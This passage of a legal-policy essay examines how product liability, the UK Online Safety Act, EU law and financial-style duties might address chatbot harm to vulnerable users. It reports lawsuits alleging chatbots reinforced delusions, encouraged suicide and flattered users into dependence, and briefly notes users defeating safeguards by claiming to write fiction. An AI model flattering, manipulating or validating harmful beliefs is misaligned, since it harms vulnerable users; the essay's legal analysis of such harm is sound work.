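The example also exposes a weakness in the argument about spreading costs. If the safeguard cost each user $1, the design without it would not be defective, and the injured people would receive nothing under this test, even though the company could cover all their losses for $1.50 per customer. Traynor's reasoning would support compensating them anyway, but American courts have generally not gone that far in design cases.

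OpenAI has published some evidence of what a safer design can achieve. It estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of conversation. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the earlier GPT-4o. Injuries may not fall by the same proportion as bad replies, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the results suggest that the model could be substantially improved without making it refuse to discuss mental health.

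A jury in California may be able to hear about that update. Courts often exclude evidence that a defendant improved its product after an accident, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule against such evidence does not apply to strict product liability claims. OpenAI could reply that it did not yet know how to build the better version when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. The families would then need evidence of what its engineers could have done in 2024 and early 2025.

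### Warnings and allergies

A product that is acceptable for most people may still need a warning for the rest. For allergies, courts require the maker to warn if a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient and would not already know about the danger. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of an egg farmer, who need not warn people with egg allergies because they can be presumed to know about the danger. The Restatement (Third) sets no minimum for a "substantial" number, and the more serious the harm, the fewer people are needed.

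Two old deodorant cases show how uncertain this is. In *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink* (1964), a New York court found no duty to warn of an allergic reaction after the maker had sold about 600,000 units and received four complaints, one for every 150,000 sold. In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), the maker had received 373 complaints from about 82 million jars, one for every 220,000. A federal appeals court still refused to reject the claim on numbers alone, and sent it back to the trial court to consider how serious the harm was and what the maker knew. Both rates are far lower than OpenAI's estimate of one in 1,430, but they count complaints of injury, while OpenAI's estimate counts people who show signs of illness.

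The rule would support warning people that a chatbot may agree with false beliefs and that long conversations can strengthen them. A teacher with bipolar disorder might read such a warning while he is well and set limits on his account, or his sister might read it and watch for trouble. Neither would learn this from a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning would help a man who was already psychotic much less. People with a peanut allergy know they have it and can put the packet back, but he would think a warning about delusions was meant for someone else.

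Henderson and his fellow drafter, Aaron Twerski, later proposed that claimants should have to suggest a "reasonable alternative warning", as Jotwell reports. That would be a useful test of claims that a chatbot company should have warned people, because it is hard to write a warning that would have made a difference. Claimants usually also have to prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Geistfeld thinks this requirement undermines the purpose of liability, and it is especially harsh on a family that must prove what a dead relative would have done. But a warning does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. Design should matter more than warnings, since the users at greatest risk are the least likely to heed them.

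### Use against the instructions

Makers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against their instructions but that they should have expected. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle, below the flame, to scent it. The cologne caught fire and burned her friend. Maryland's highest court held that a jury could find the maker at fault for not warning that the cologne was flammable. It was enough that the maker could have foreseen someone bringing the cologne near a flame, even if it could not have foreseen someone using it to scent a candle.

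By the same reasoning, a provider would only have to foresee that some users would be delusional and talk to the chatbot about their delusions, not that a man would believe his dead brother was giving him orders. The same rule weakens any defence based on OpenAI's terms of use.

The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If so, the reply endangered only people who took the medicine and followed the schedule. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can foresee that people with chronic illnesses will ask it about their treatment, regardless of its terms of use.

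The Restatement (Third) does not require companies to guard against every conceivable abuse. A user who spends hours defeating a chatbot's safeguards has a weaker claim than one who just says that he is desperate. Cases between these two are harder. For example, if many users get around a safeguard by saying that they are writing fiction, the provider must expect it, but a stricter rule would also restrict real novelists.

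### Whether a chatbot is a product

None of these rules applies unless the thing that caused the injury is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas and information in a book are not a product. But it said aeronautical charts are different because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. In *James v. Meow Media*, the school shooting case, the Sixth Circuit likewise refused to treat the content of games and films as a product.

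The leading decision about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations.

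That distinction is easy to apply to age checks but hard to apply to the way a chatbot talks. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and it learns to agree with almost anything they say. Its agreeableness is a result of design, but users encounter it only as words. A sensible test would be whether the claimant objects to one idea or to a tendency that appears across many conversations. The company can measure a tendency to agree with delusional users and reduce it without banning any subject or opinion.

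Judge Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model puts together should count as speech. She did allow Character.AI to argue that its users have a right to receive such speech. The California court in *McCollum* had treated Osbourne's songs very differently, and the First Amendment was the main reason the family lost. But Conway was deciding only whether Garcia's case could continue, and she assumed for that purpose that Garcia's allegations were true.

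No higher court will review Judge Conway's reasoning in Garcia's suit, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case. They also agreed to settle cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and did not publish the terms. Other judges may find Conway's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI denies that product liability law covers ChatGPT. If the law does apply, the Raine family can argue that an alternative design was available. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the technology was affordable. It is less clear that a similar block would have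 been safe, since cutting off a suicidal user can also do harm.

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that the Californian cases be coordinated so that one judge could manage their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. Judge Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

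Most of the known cases involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which described eight cases. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. A ruling that depended on the users' age would therefore leave most of these cases unresolved, so the court will have to decide what a maker owes to susceptible adults.

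In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. One joined the coordinated cases in state court. OpenAI has failed to stop the other, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Product liability may suit Adams's estate better than a duty modelled on *Tarasoff*, because California allows bystanders to sue over defective products. Her estate would not have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with her son or that he had named her as a target.

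The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that state attorneys general filed separately on 14 October 2026, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Tech Justice Law expects the private suits it filed that week to join the coordinated proceeding.

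The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. They point to its age ratings of 12 and 13 for the app and its promises about safety research, and allege that it made ChatGPT flatter users and imitate human feelings so that users would come to depend on it. These claims depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product, because a company can mislead consumers about a service too. They also bear on the consumer-expectation test, because a company that tells parents an app is suitable for a 13-year-old will find it hard to argue later that parents should have expected it to be dangerous.

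### A jury's verdict on compulsive use

A jury has considered a similar argument about social media. The claimant in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman, said she started watching YouTube at 6 and using Instagram at 9. She alleged that features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback led her to use the platforms compulsively and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial in Los Angeles. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design or operation of their services and in failing to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

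The verdict is relevant to chatbots because most people who scroll through Instagram do not become suicidal. The companies argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from elsewhere in her life, including her home, but the jury still found that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. Companies will make that argument again. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over whether jurors in the next group of trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes. That evidence could help a company show that something else caused the injury, or help a claimant show that the company should have designed for children with few other sources of comfort.

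*K.G.M.* offers less support on whether software is a product. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims to continue. Families suing OpenAI could likewise pursue negligence claims if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service. They would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they could still rely on evidence about the design.

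### The European directive and a bill in Congress

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants can recover for medically recognised damage to their psychological health as well as for physical injury. A person who suffered a psychotic episode might therefore have a claim, but someone who was only upset would not.

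A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and the specific needs of the group of users it is intended for. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the directive's explanatory text gives children's behaviour as an example.

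The provision on user groups would help most against a companion chatbot that its maker advertised to lonely people. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for almost everyone, so it would be hard to argue that the product was meant specifically for people with psychosis. Under the explanatory text, courts should also consider the safety the public at large may expect, not what one individual expects. A susceptible user of a general-purpose chatbot would probably do better relying on foreseeable use and arguing that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage a suicidal person.

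Some difficulty over information remains. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes information as such, so a provider may argue that a harmful reply is only information. The injured user will say that the fault lies in the software that produced it. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot composes the advice it gives, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's.

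The directive will soon cover chatbots that were already on the market before it applies, because a substantial modification can count as a new product, even if the company makes it through a software update, and providers now release new models every few months. The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude this liability. They have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but a provider could hardly use it now for a chatbot's tendency to agree with delusional users.

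In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products nationwide, settling by statute a question that Judge Conway decided only provisionally in *Garcia*. It would also let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and stop developers from using contract terms to avoid liability unreasonably. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and appears to have gone no further. The senators will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

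## Regulating the service as a whole under the Online Safety Act

Product liability can push a company to redesign its chatbot, but a court acts only after someone has been hurt and has sued. If a new version of a chatbot seriously injures 500 people a year and the first case takes four years to reach judgment, 2,000 people will have been injured by then, and the judgment will settle only one claim. A regulator can require the provider to look for the danger before releasing the new version and to reduce it for everyone.

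A regulator also avoids some of the problems that defeat individual claimants. Graham Calvert lost his case because he would have ruined himself with another bookmaker, but a regulator can act against a careless company without proving that it caused any one person's loss. It can also set out precautions in advance, which addresses the concern of the judges in *James v. Meow Media* that nobody could tell from a verdict which precaution the jury had found missing.

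The disadvantage of regulating the service as a whole is that injured people receive nothing. Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, although it can use them to judge whether a service is doing enough.

The UK adopted this approach in the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 1 describes duties to identify, mitigate and manage risks of harm, including risks that "particularly affect individuals with a certain characteristic". That wording suits vulnerability-dependent harm well, at least where the vulnerability is lasting. But the duties concern only harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity that is harmful to children. They do not cover a susceptible adult harmed by lawful content.

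### What the Act requires

Every provider of a service covered by the Act must first assess, in writing, the risk that its users will encounter illegal content. The assessment must consider who the users are, how the service's features work and how severe the harm could be. The provider must also repeat it before making any significant change, as the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. Releasing a new chatbot model would presumably count as such a change.

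The provider must then take proportionate steps to reduce the risks it has found, and remove illegal content when it learns of it. For "priority" offences, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and encouraging suicide, it must also try to stop users from encountering the content. These duties took effect in March 2025. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend particular measures, but a provider may choose others if they protect users equally well. On 16 November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid one new code and changes to four existing codes before Parliament. Murray (2026) says in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* that they are aimed at child sexual abuse, grooming, terrorism and other serious illegal harms.

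Services that children are likely to use have further duties, which took effect in July 2025. They must assess the risks to children separately and protect them from some lawful content too. They must keep all children away from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children in at-risk age groups from bullying and violent content.

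For adults, the Act offers only tools, which the largest social media services must provide. These let adults reduce their chance of seeing lawful content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or have the service warn them about it. Ministers set the threshold for this duty at 34 million UK users for services that recommend posts, or 7 million if users can also pass on each other's posts. The tools resemble self-exclusion because the user chooses the protection, but she can turn it off at any time. They also filter what other people post, so they would do little for someone harmed by a private conversation with a chatbot.

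### Ordinary adults and an appreciable number of children

A law about lawful but harmful content has to specify whom the content must harm. Section 60 of the Act, *Content that is harmful to children*, lists certain kinds of content and then adds any other kind that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". The Act gives no figure for "appreciable", but the test refers to a number of children rather than a share, so content that rarely causes harm can qualify if enough children see it. If 5 million British children saw a kind of post that seriously harmed one in a thousand of them, it would harm 5,000 children, which would be hard to call negligible. Ofcom has applied the test to content that promotes depression and hopelessness, which many teenagers can read without lasting harm.

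Section 60 excludes harm that flows from a post's potential financial impact. If a post tempted a teenager into ruinous bets, the money he lost would therefore not count towards this test.

The UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) would instead have covered content that created a material risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". On its own, this test would exclude most harm that depends on a person's vulnerability, as Lord Wright's normal standard of susceptibility did in *Bourhill v Young*. For example, it would not cover a reply that comforts 999 bereaved people but harms one, because that reply would not harm an ordinary adult.

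But the draft contained two exceptions. If content was likely to especially affect a particular group, the company had to consider its effect on a hypothetical adult from that group. If the company knew something about the particular adult the content was directed at, it had to consider the effect on that person, taking into account any characteristics it had inferred. Almost everything a chatbot writes is directed at one person whom the provider knows a good deal about, so the second exception might have mattered more than the general test if Parliament had kept these rules and applied them to chatbots.

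Even then, the largest services would only have had to state in their terms how they dealt with such content and apply those terms consistently. They could have chosen to leave the content up. The government revised the proposal in 2022 and dropped it that November. Critics had argued that it made some legal speech risky to host, and that companies would delete too much to stay out of trouble. Ministers agreed that this threatened free expression. They kept the duties for children and relied on the tools to protect adults.

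The free-speech objection is strong for social media, because deleting a post removes it for every reader. It is weaker for a chatbot, which can answer one user cautiously without changing its answers to anyone else. The government made its decision the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ministers had no reason to consider this difference.

### Encouraging serious self-harm

The Online Safety Act also created a crime of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm. Encouraging suicide was already a crime. Serious self-harm means an injury that amounts to grievous bodily harm. The offender must do something capable of encouraging or assisting it, such as sending a message, and must intend that effect. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was injured, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ministers have since added the self-harm offence to the priority list.

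The requirement of intention is hard to apply when a chatbot urges someone to hurt herself, because a language model has no intention that the criminal law recognises. A service has to treat content as illegal only if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the state of mind. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that a service has no duty to act on content that does not meet the definition of illegal content.

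Winston Taylor thinks the Act does not settle whose intention counts, though section 192 gives a partial answer by requiring services to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. That rule works when someone builds a chatbot to torment people, but a provider that trains its chatbot to be agreeable does not intend its users to harm themselves, even if it has been reckless about the risk. Singapore's highest court left a similar gap in *Quoine v B2C2* when it used the programmer's state of mind to determine that of the trading program.

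### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act mainly covers two kinds of service. A user-to-user service lets people come across what other users have posted, generated or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The Act also requires services that publish pornography to check their users' ages.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published on 18 December 2025, applies these definitions to chatbots. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of the following conditions:

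- people can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

The Act covers Character.AI because its users can create characters for other users to talk to. It also covers a chatbot in a group chat. Winston Taylor thinks Replika, where each person talks privately to their own companion, does not count as a user-to-user service. The Act covers a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as a search service if it searches the web. It would not cover a chatbot that answered only from what it learned in training and did not let users share its answers, unless the chatbot could produce pornography.

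These distinctions have little to do with danger. The bereaved man has less protection if he talks to a companion that nobody else can see than if he uses one from a public library of characters, although the private conversation may be harder to notice.

Even if the Act covers a chatbot service, it may not cover everything the chatbot writes. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) points out that user-generated content must be something another user may encounter. Ofcom told companies in 2024 that whatever a user-made character writes counts as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer, doubts that this applies to private conversations between one user and the character.

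Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act's search duties cover chatbot answers. Winston Taylor observes that the Act defines search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a request, without limiting them to other people's pages. On that reading, an answer that a chatbot composes from web pages could count. Rei-Anderson thinks the duties extend at most to the material the chatbot finds, and perhaps not even to that, because the chatbot may run the search without a request from the user. Neither reading clearly covers a reply to the bereaved man that involves no search. OpenAI could therefore have duties as a search provider but none that apply to the conversation that harmed him.

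### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In early February it decided it could not investigate xAI over images from the standalone Grok service, because the Act did not cover them.

On 16 February Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that the government would seek new powers, and Parliament granted them in two statutes at the end of April. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit priority offences. Both Houses must approve the regulations. Ministers can apply the illegal-content duties to any internet service capable of generating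 AI content. They can also drop the requirement that a user generated the content, so the duties could cover a chatbot's own replies.

Ministers may also change any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot. They could use that power to solve the problem of intention, for example by treating a reply as illegal if a person would commit a crime by intentionally sending the same words. However, they cannot change the Act's definition of harm. The power also does not cover lawful replies, even dangerous ones, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out.

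The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 goes beyond illegal content, but only for children. Ministers can use it to require services to keep children out, restrict particular features or limit when and for how long children use them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out how the government would use these powers in two papers. In June, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) announced that under-18s would lose access to chatbots whose main purpose is sexual relationships. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but users would have to prove they were adults to reach sexually explicit features. In July, DSIT's second *Growing up in the online world* paper (2026) promised mandatory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots, with experts to advise on their length and frequency. The government also promised action on chatbots that give children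 harmful mental health advice. It will consider options including banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards are not enough, but has not committed to a ban.

The government has not yet made the regulations for chatbots. It promised to lay its first regulations on children's access before the end of 2026, but those concern social media. On 8 December it opened a consultation on extending the illegal-content duties to more chatbots. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027 and also covers image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the department now responsible for online safety, promises regulations in 2027.

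### What a susceptible adult would gain

Suppose a depressed woman of 30 tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it encourages her. The government has this sort of reply in mind, since its press release lists content that encourages or assists suicide among the illegal material it wants to reduce. If the regulations also deal with intention, the provider will have to assess the risk of such replies and design its chatbot to avoid them for all users, so she will not need to prove what the provider knew about her.

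The new power would do almost nothing for the bereaved man, because it is not a crime to tell him that his experience is real and that he should trust it. It would not help the teacher with bipolar disorder either, since a chatbot may lawfully praise a bad business plan or help him apply for a loan. These users can come to serious harm even if every reply they receive is lawful, and ministers cannot use the new power to address that harm.

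Mandatory breaks stop at 18, so they will not help these adults either. A boy who has relied on a chatbot through a long depression will lose that protection on his 18th birthday, even though his illness has not changed. The government planned special social media settings for 16- and 17-year-olds because it was worried about a similar "cliff-edge" at 16.

Adults have some protection under medical rules. DSIT says that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A general-purpose chatbot makes no such claim, even if thousands of people use it in place of a therapist.

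Companies may also keep less evidence when an adult dies than when a child does. Once a further provision of the Crime and Policing Act takes effect, coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom of most deaths of children aged 5 to 17 within five working days, so that Ofcom can order companies to keep records of the child's internet use. The provision does not cover adults, although most known lawsuits against OpenAI concern them.

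The law could require a provider to measure how often its chatbot reinforces delusions, publish the result and explain what it had done about it. Adults would still be free to discuss anything they liked. The strongest argument for regulating only illegal content is that adults are entitled to lawful conversation without government supervision, which would be a good reason not to ban subjects or opinions but is a weaker reason not to require testing.

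Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two-thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that some people of all ages turn to them for companionship.

### How Ofcom has enforced the Act

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service. By June 2026 it had opened more than 100 investigations and issued just over £4 million in fines in total, according to DSIT. Rei-Anderson observes that Ofcom had mostly pursued easy targets, such as pornography sites with weak age checks and suicide forums.

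Ofcom's cases against AI services have concerned sexual content, and none is about a chatbot that worsened a user's delusions or depression. Katten reports that Ofcom fined a site that used AI to "undress" people in photographs because it lacked proper age checks. Ofcom is also investigating whether X assessed the risks before it introduced or changed Grok, and whether it protected users from illegal images and children from pornography. X has since taken steps to stop Grok from making intimate images of people. In January, Ofcom also opened an investigation into age checks at Novi, which runs the AI companion service Joi.com.

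It is hard to show that the Act has made users safer so far. In November 2026, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked witnesses about an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's duties began (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Nine months is a short time to judge a law of this size, and exposure is only a rough guide to injury. The same content may seriously harm a few children and leave most unaffected, so the most dangerous cases could become more or less common even if total exposure stayed level.

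Ofcom's head of online safety warned companies in a letter, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, not to put off their existing duties while they waited for new ones (Griffiths, 2026). Such delay is a real risk when a government announces changes every few months.

### The European Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. These companies must assess "systemic" risks from their services at least once a year, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The risks include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health. They also expressly include serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

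That last category makes the European law wider than the British one, because it protects adults and applies even when there is no crime. A provider covered by it would have to consider whether its design encouraged delusions or unhealthy attachment, even if every reply was lawful.

ChatGPT's search feature had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid because it answers queries like a search engine and also lets users build customised versions for others, like a platform. They want OpenAI to assess the risks of both functions.

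The classification matters for susceptible users. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries. Duties that applied only to those queries would exclude more than half of what people ask, probably including most conversations about grief or fear. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT serves the same purpose when it answers from its training, and that the law should treat both kinds of answer the same way. This is sensible policy, but it stretches the definition, which refers to searching websites. The argument also applies better to factual questions than to requests for comfort.

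A tendency built into a model used by 120 million people is better seen as a "systemic" risk even if it harms few of them, though a company could argue that a harm to one user in a thousand is an individual misfortune. If the tendency seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 1,200 people.

### The Consumer Duty in financial services

Britain already has a broader model in financial services. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, introduced in July 2023, requires the banks, insurers and lenders it regulates to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. The regulator defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It identifies four causes of vulnerability: poor health, life events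 such as bereavement, little ability to withstand a financial shock, and limited knowledge or confidence. Its surveys suggest that about half of British adults have at least one of them.

A firm must plan for vulnerable customers before it knows who they are. It has to consider their needs when it designs a product, test whether they can understand its letters, and check whether they fare worse than other customers. For example, a bank might find that recently widowed customers pay far more in overdraft charges than others, and change how it handles accounts after a death. It could do this without assessing anyone's grief, even if the charges were lawful.

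A chatbot provider could similarly run its model through simulated conversations with people in the early stages of mania or psychosis, compare the results with those for other users and correct the worst differences before release. This would protect the bereaved man better than anything in the Online Safety Act, because the provider would assess how people like him fared rather than whether a reply was illegal.

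The comparison has limits, partly because it is harder to measure whether a conversation turned out well than to count a bank's overdraft charges. Financial firms also need authorisation to operate, which gives their regulator unusual power over them. Like the Online Safety Act, the Consumer Duty leaves enforcement mainly to the regulator, which decided not to let customers sue firms directly for breaking it.

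### Whether chatbot rules would overcomplicate the Act

Some lawyers agree that chatbots need regulation but doubt that it belongs in this Act. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the technology lawyer Lauro Fava says that Parliament designed the rules for social media and search, so chatbots would probably need a separate set. He says this would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. He prefers laws that state what companies must achieve and let them decide how, because such laws are quicker to pass and stay useful for longer.

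Rei-Anderson's more basic objection is that simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would leave companies assessing the wrong thing. The Act's risk assessments cover how easily, quickly and widely content may spread. A chatbot's replies to a delusional man do not spread, and the danger lies in how he responds to them over weeks. Rei-Anderson also warns that providers might have to monitor private conversations to comply, and that sites offering downloadable models could not realistically check each one.

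The case for detailed rules is that companies and users need to know what the law requires of companies. Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet law and a severe critic of the Act, defends this level of detail in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*. When the Children's Commissioner for England complained that Ofcom's code for children read like a technical document written for companies, Smith replied that this was its purpose. The Act requires codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what each measure involves. Users need that certainty too, because a company unsure of its duties may restrict lawful speech to be safe.

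Broad objectives also need detailed guidance. The Consumer Duty states its aim in one sentence, but the Financial Conduct Authority published more than 100 pages of guidance to explain it. A chatbot company told only to "avoid foreseeable harm" would soon ask whether it had to interrupt a grieving user, and after how many messages.

The new powers also allow ministers to make different rules for different AI services and to exempt some. This matters because the government once estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that four-fifths of the 25,000 in the UK had fewer than ten employees. A rule requiring the largest chatbot providers to test their models on simulated users in crisis would add a page or two to the statute and would not affect volunteer-run forums. It would also avoid much of Rei-Anderson's privacy concern, because the company would test its model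 rather than read its customers' conversations. But ministers would need another Act to impose it for lawful replies to adults, because the power Parliament gave them in April does not cover those replies.

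## Banning exploitation and protecting named groups

Even after a chatbot has been tested on simulated users, someone must decide how many injuries are acceptable. A legislature can settle part of that question in advance by banning a practice outright or by giving special protection to a named group such as children. The company then only has to determine whether it engages in the banned practice or whether the user belongs to the protected group.

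### The case for fixed rules

Some ways of treating fragile people seem wrong no matter how many other people benefit. Suppose a companion chatbot tells recently widowed subscribers, late at night, that it is afraid of being left alone, and then offers them a £10 upgrade. Most of those who pay enjoy the upgrade and forget about it, but a few pay repeatedly until their savings are gone. The practice could do good on average if enough customers were satisfied, as with the agreeable reply to the thousand bereaved users. Few people would accept that as a defence, because the company noticed its customers' grief and made money from it. The moral case for a ban is weaker for the bereaved man in the opening example, since his provider noticed nothing and was not trying to sell him anything.

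Fixed rules are also easier to apply. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard but less to follow and enforce, so it is worth writing when the same situation keeps arising. Chatbots hold so many conversations that no company could get legal advice on each one. An engineer can build a product that refuses romantic role-play to anyone under 18, but an instruction to take reasonable care of lonely people gives her much less guidance about what to build.

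Any fixed line will be in the wrong place for some people. An age limit restricts a sensible 17-year-old and does not protect a desperate man of 40. A rule about a practice avoids this problem because it covers everyone. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes one such rule, banning undisclosed advertising in conversations with companion chatbots. Figueroa accepts that the loss to any one user may look trivial, and bases the argument on the effect across millions of conversations that people take for friendship. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular user was lonely. But the ban would not stop the widows' upgrade if the app clearly labelled it as a purchase.

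### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the EU has added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

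Article 5(1)(b) bans marketing or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A regulator has to establish all of these elements.

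Age covers both old and young people. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the teacher with bipolar disorder would probably qualify. For social or economic situations, the Act's explanatory text cites people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities as examples.

The word "exploits" may cause more difficulty than the list of protected groups. A chatbot that agrees with everybody does not obviously exploit a user harmed by its agreement, and the provider would argue that it treated him like every other user. That argument is weaker if the provider knew from its own tests that the chatbot kept delusional users talking for longer and did not change it.

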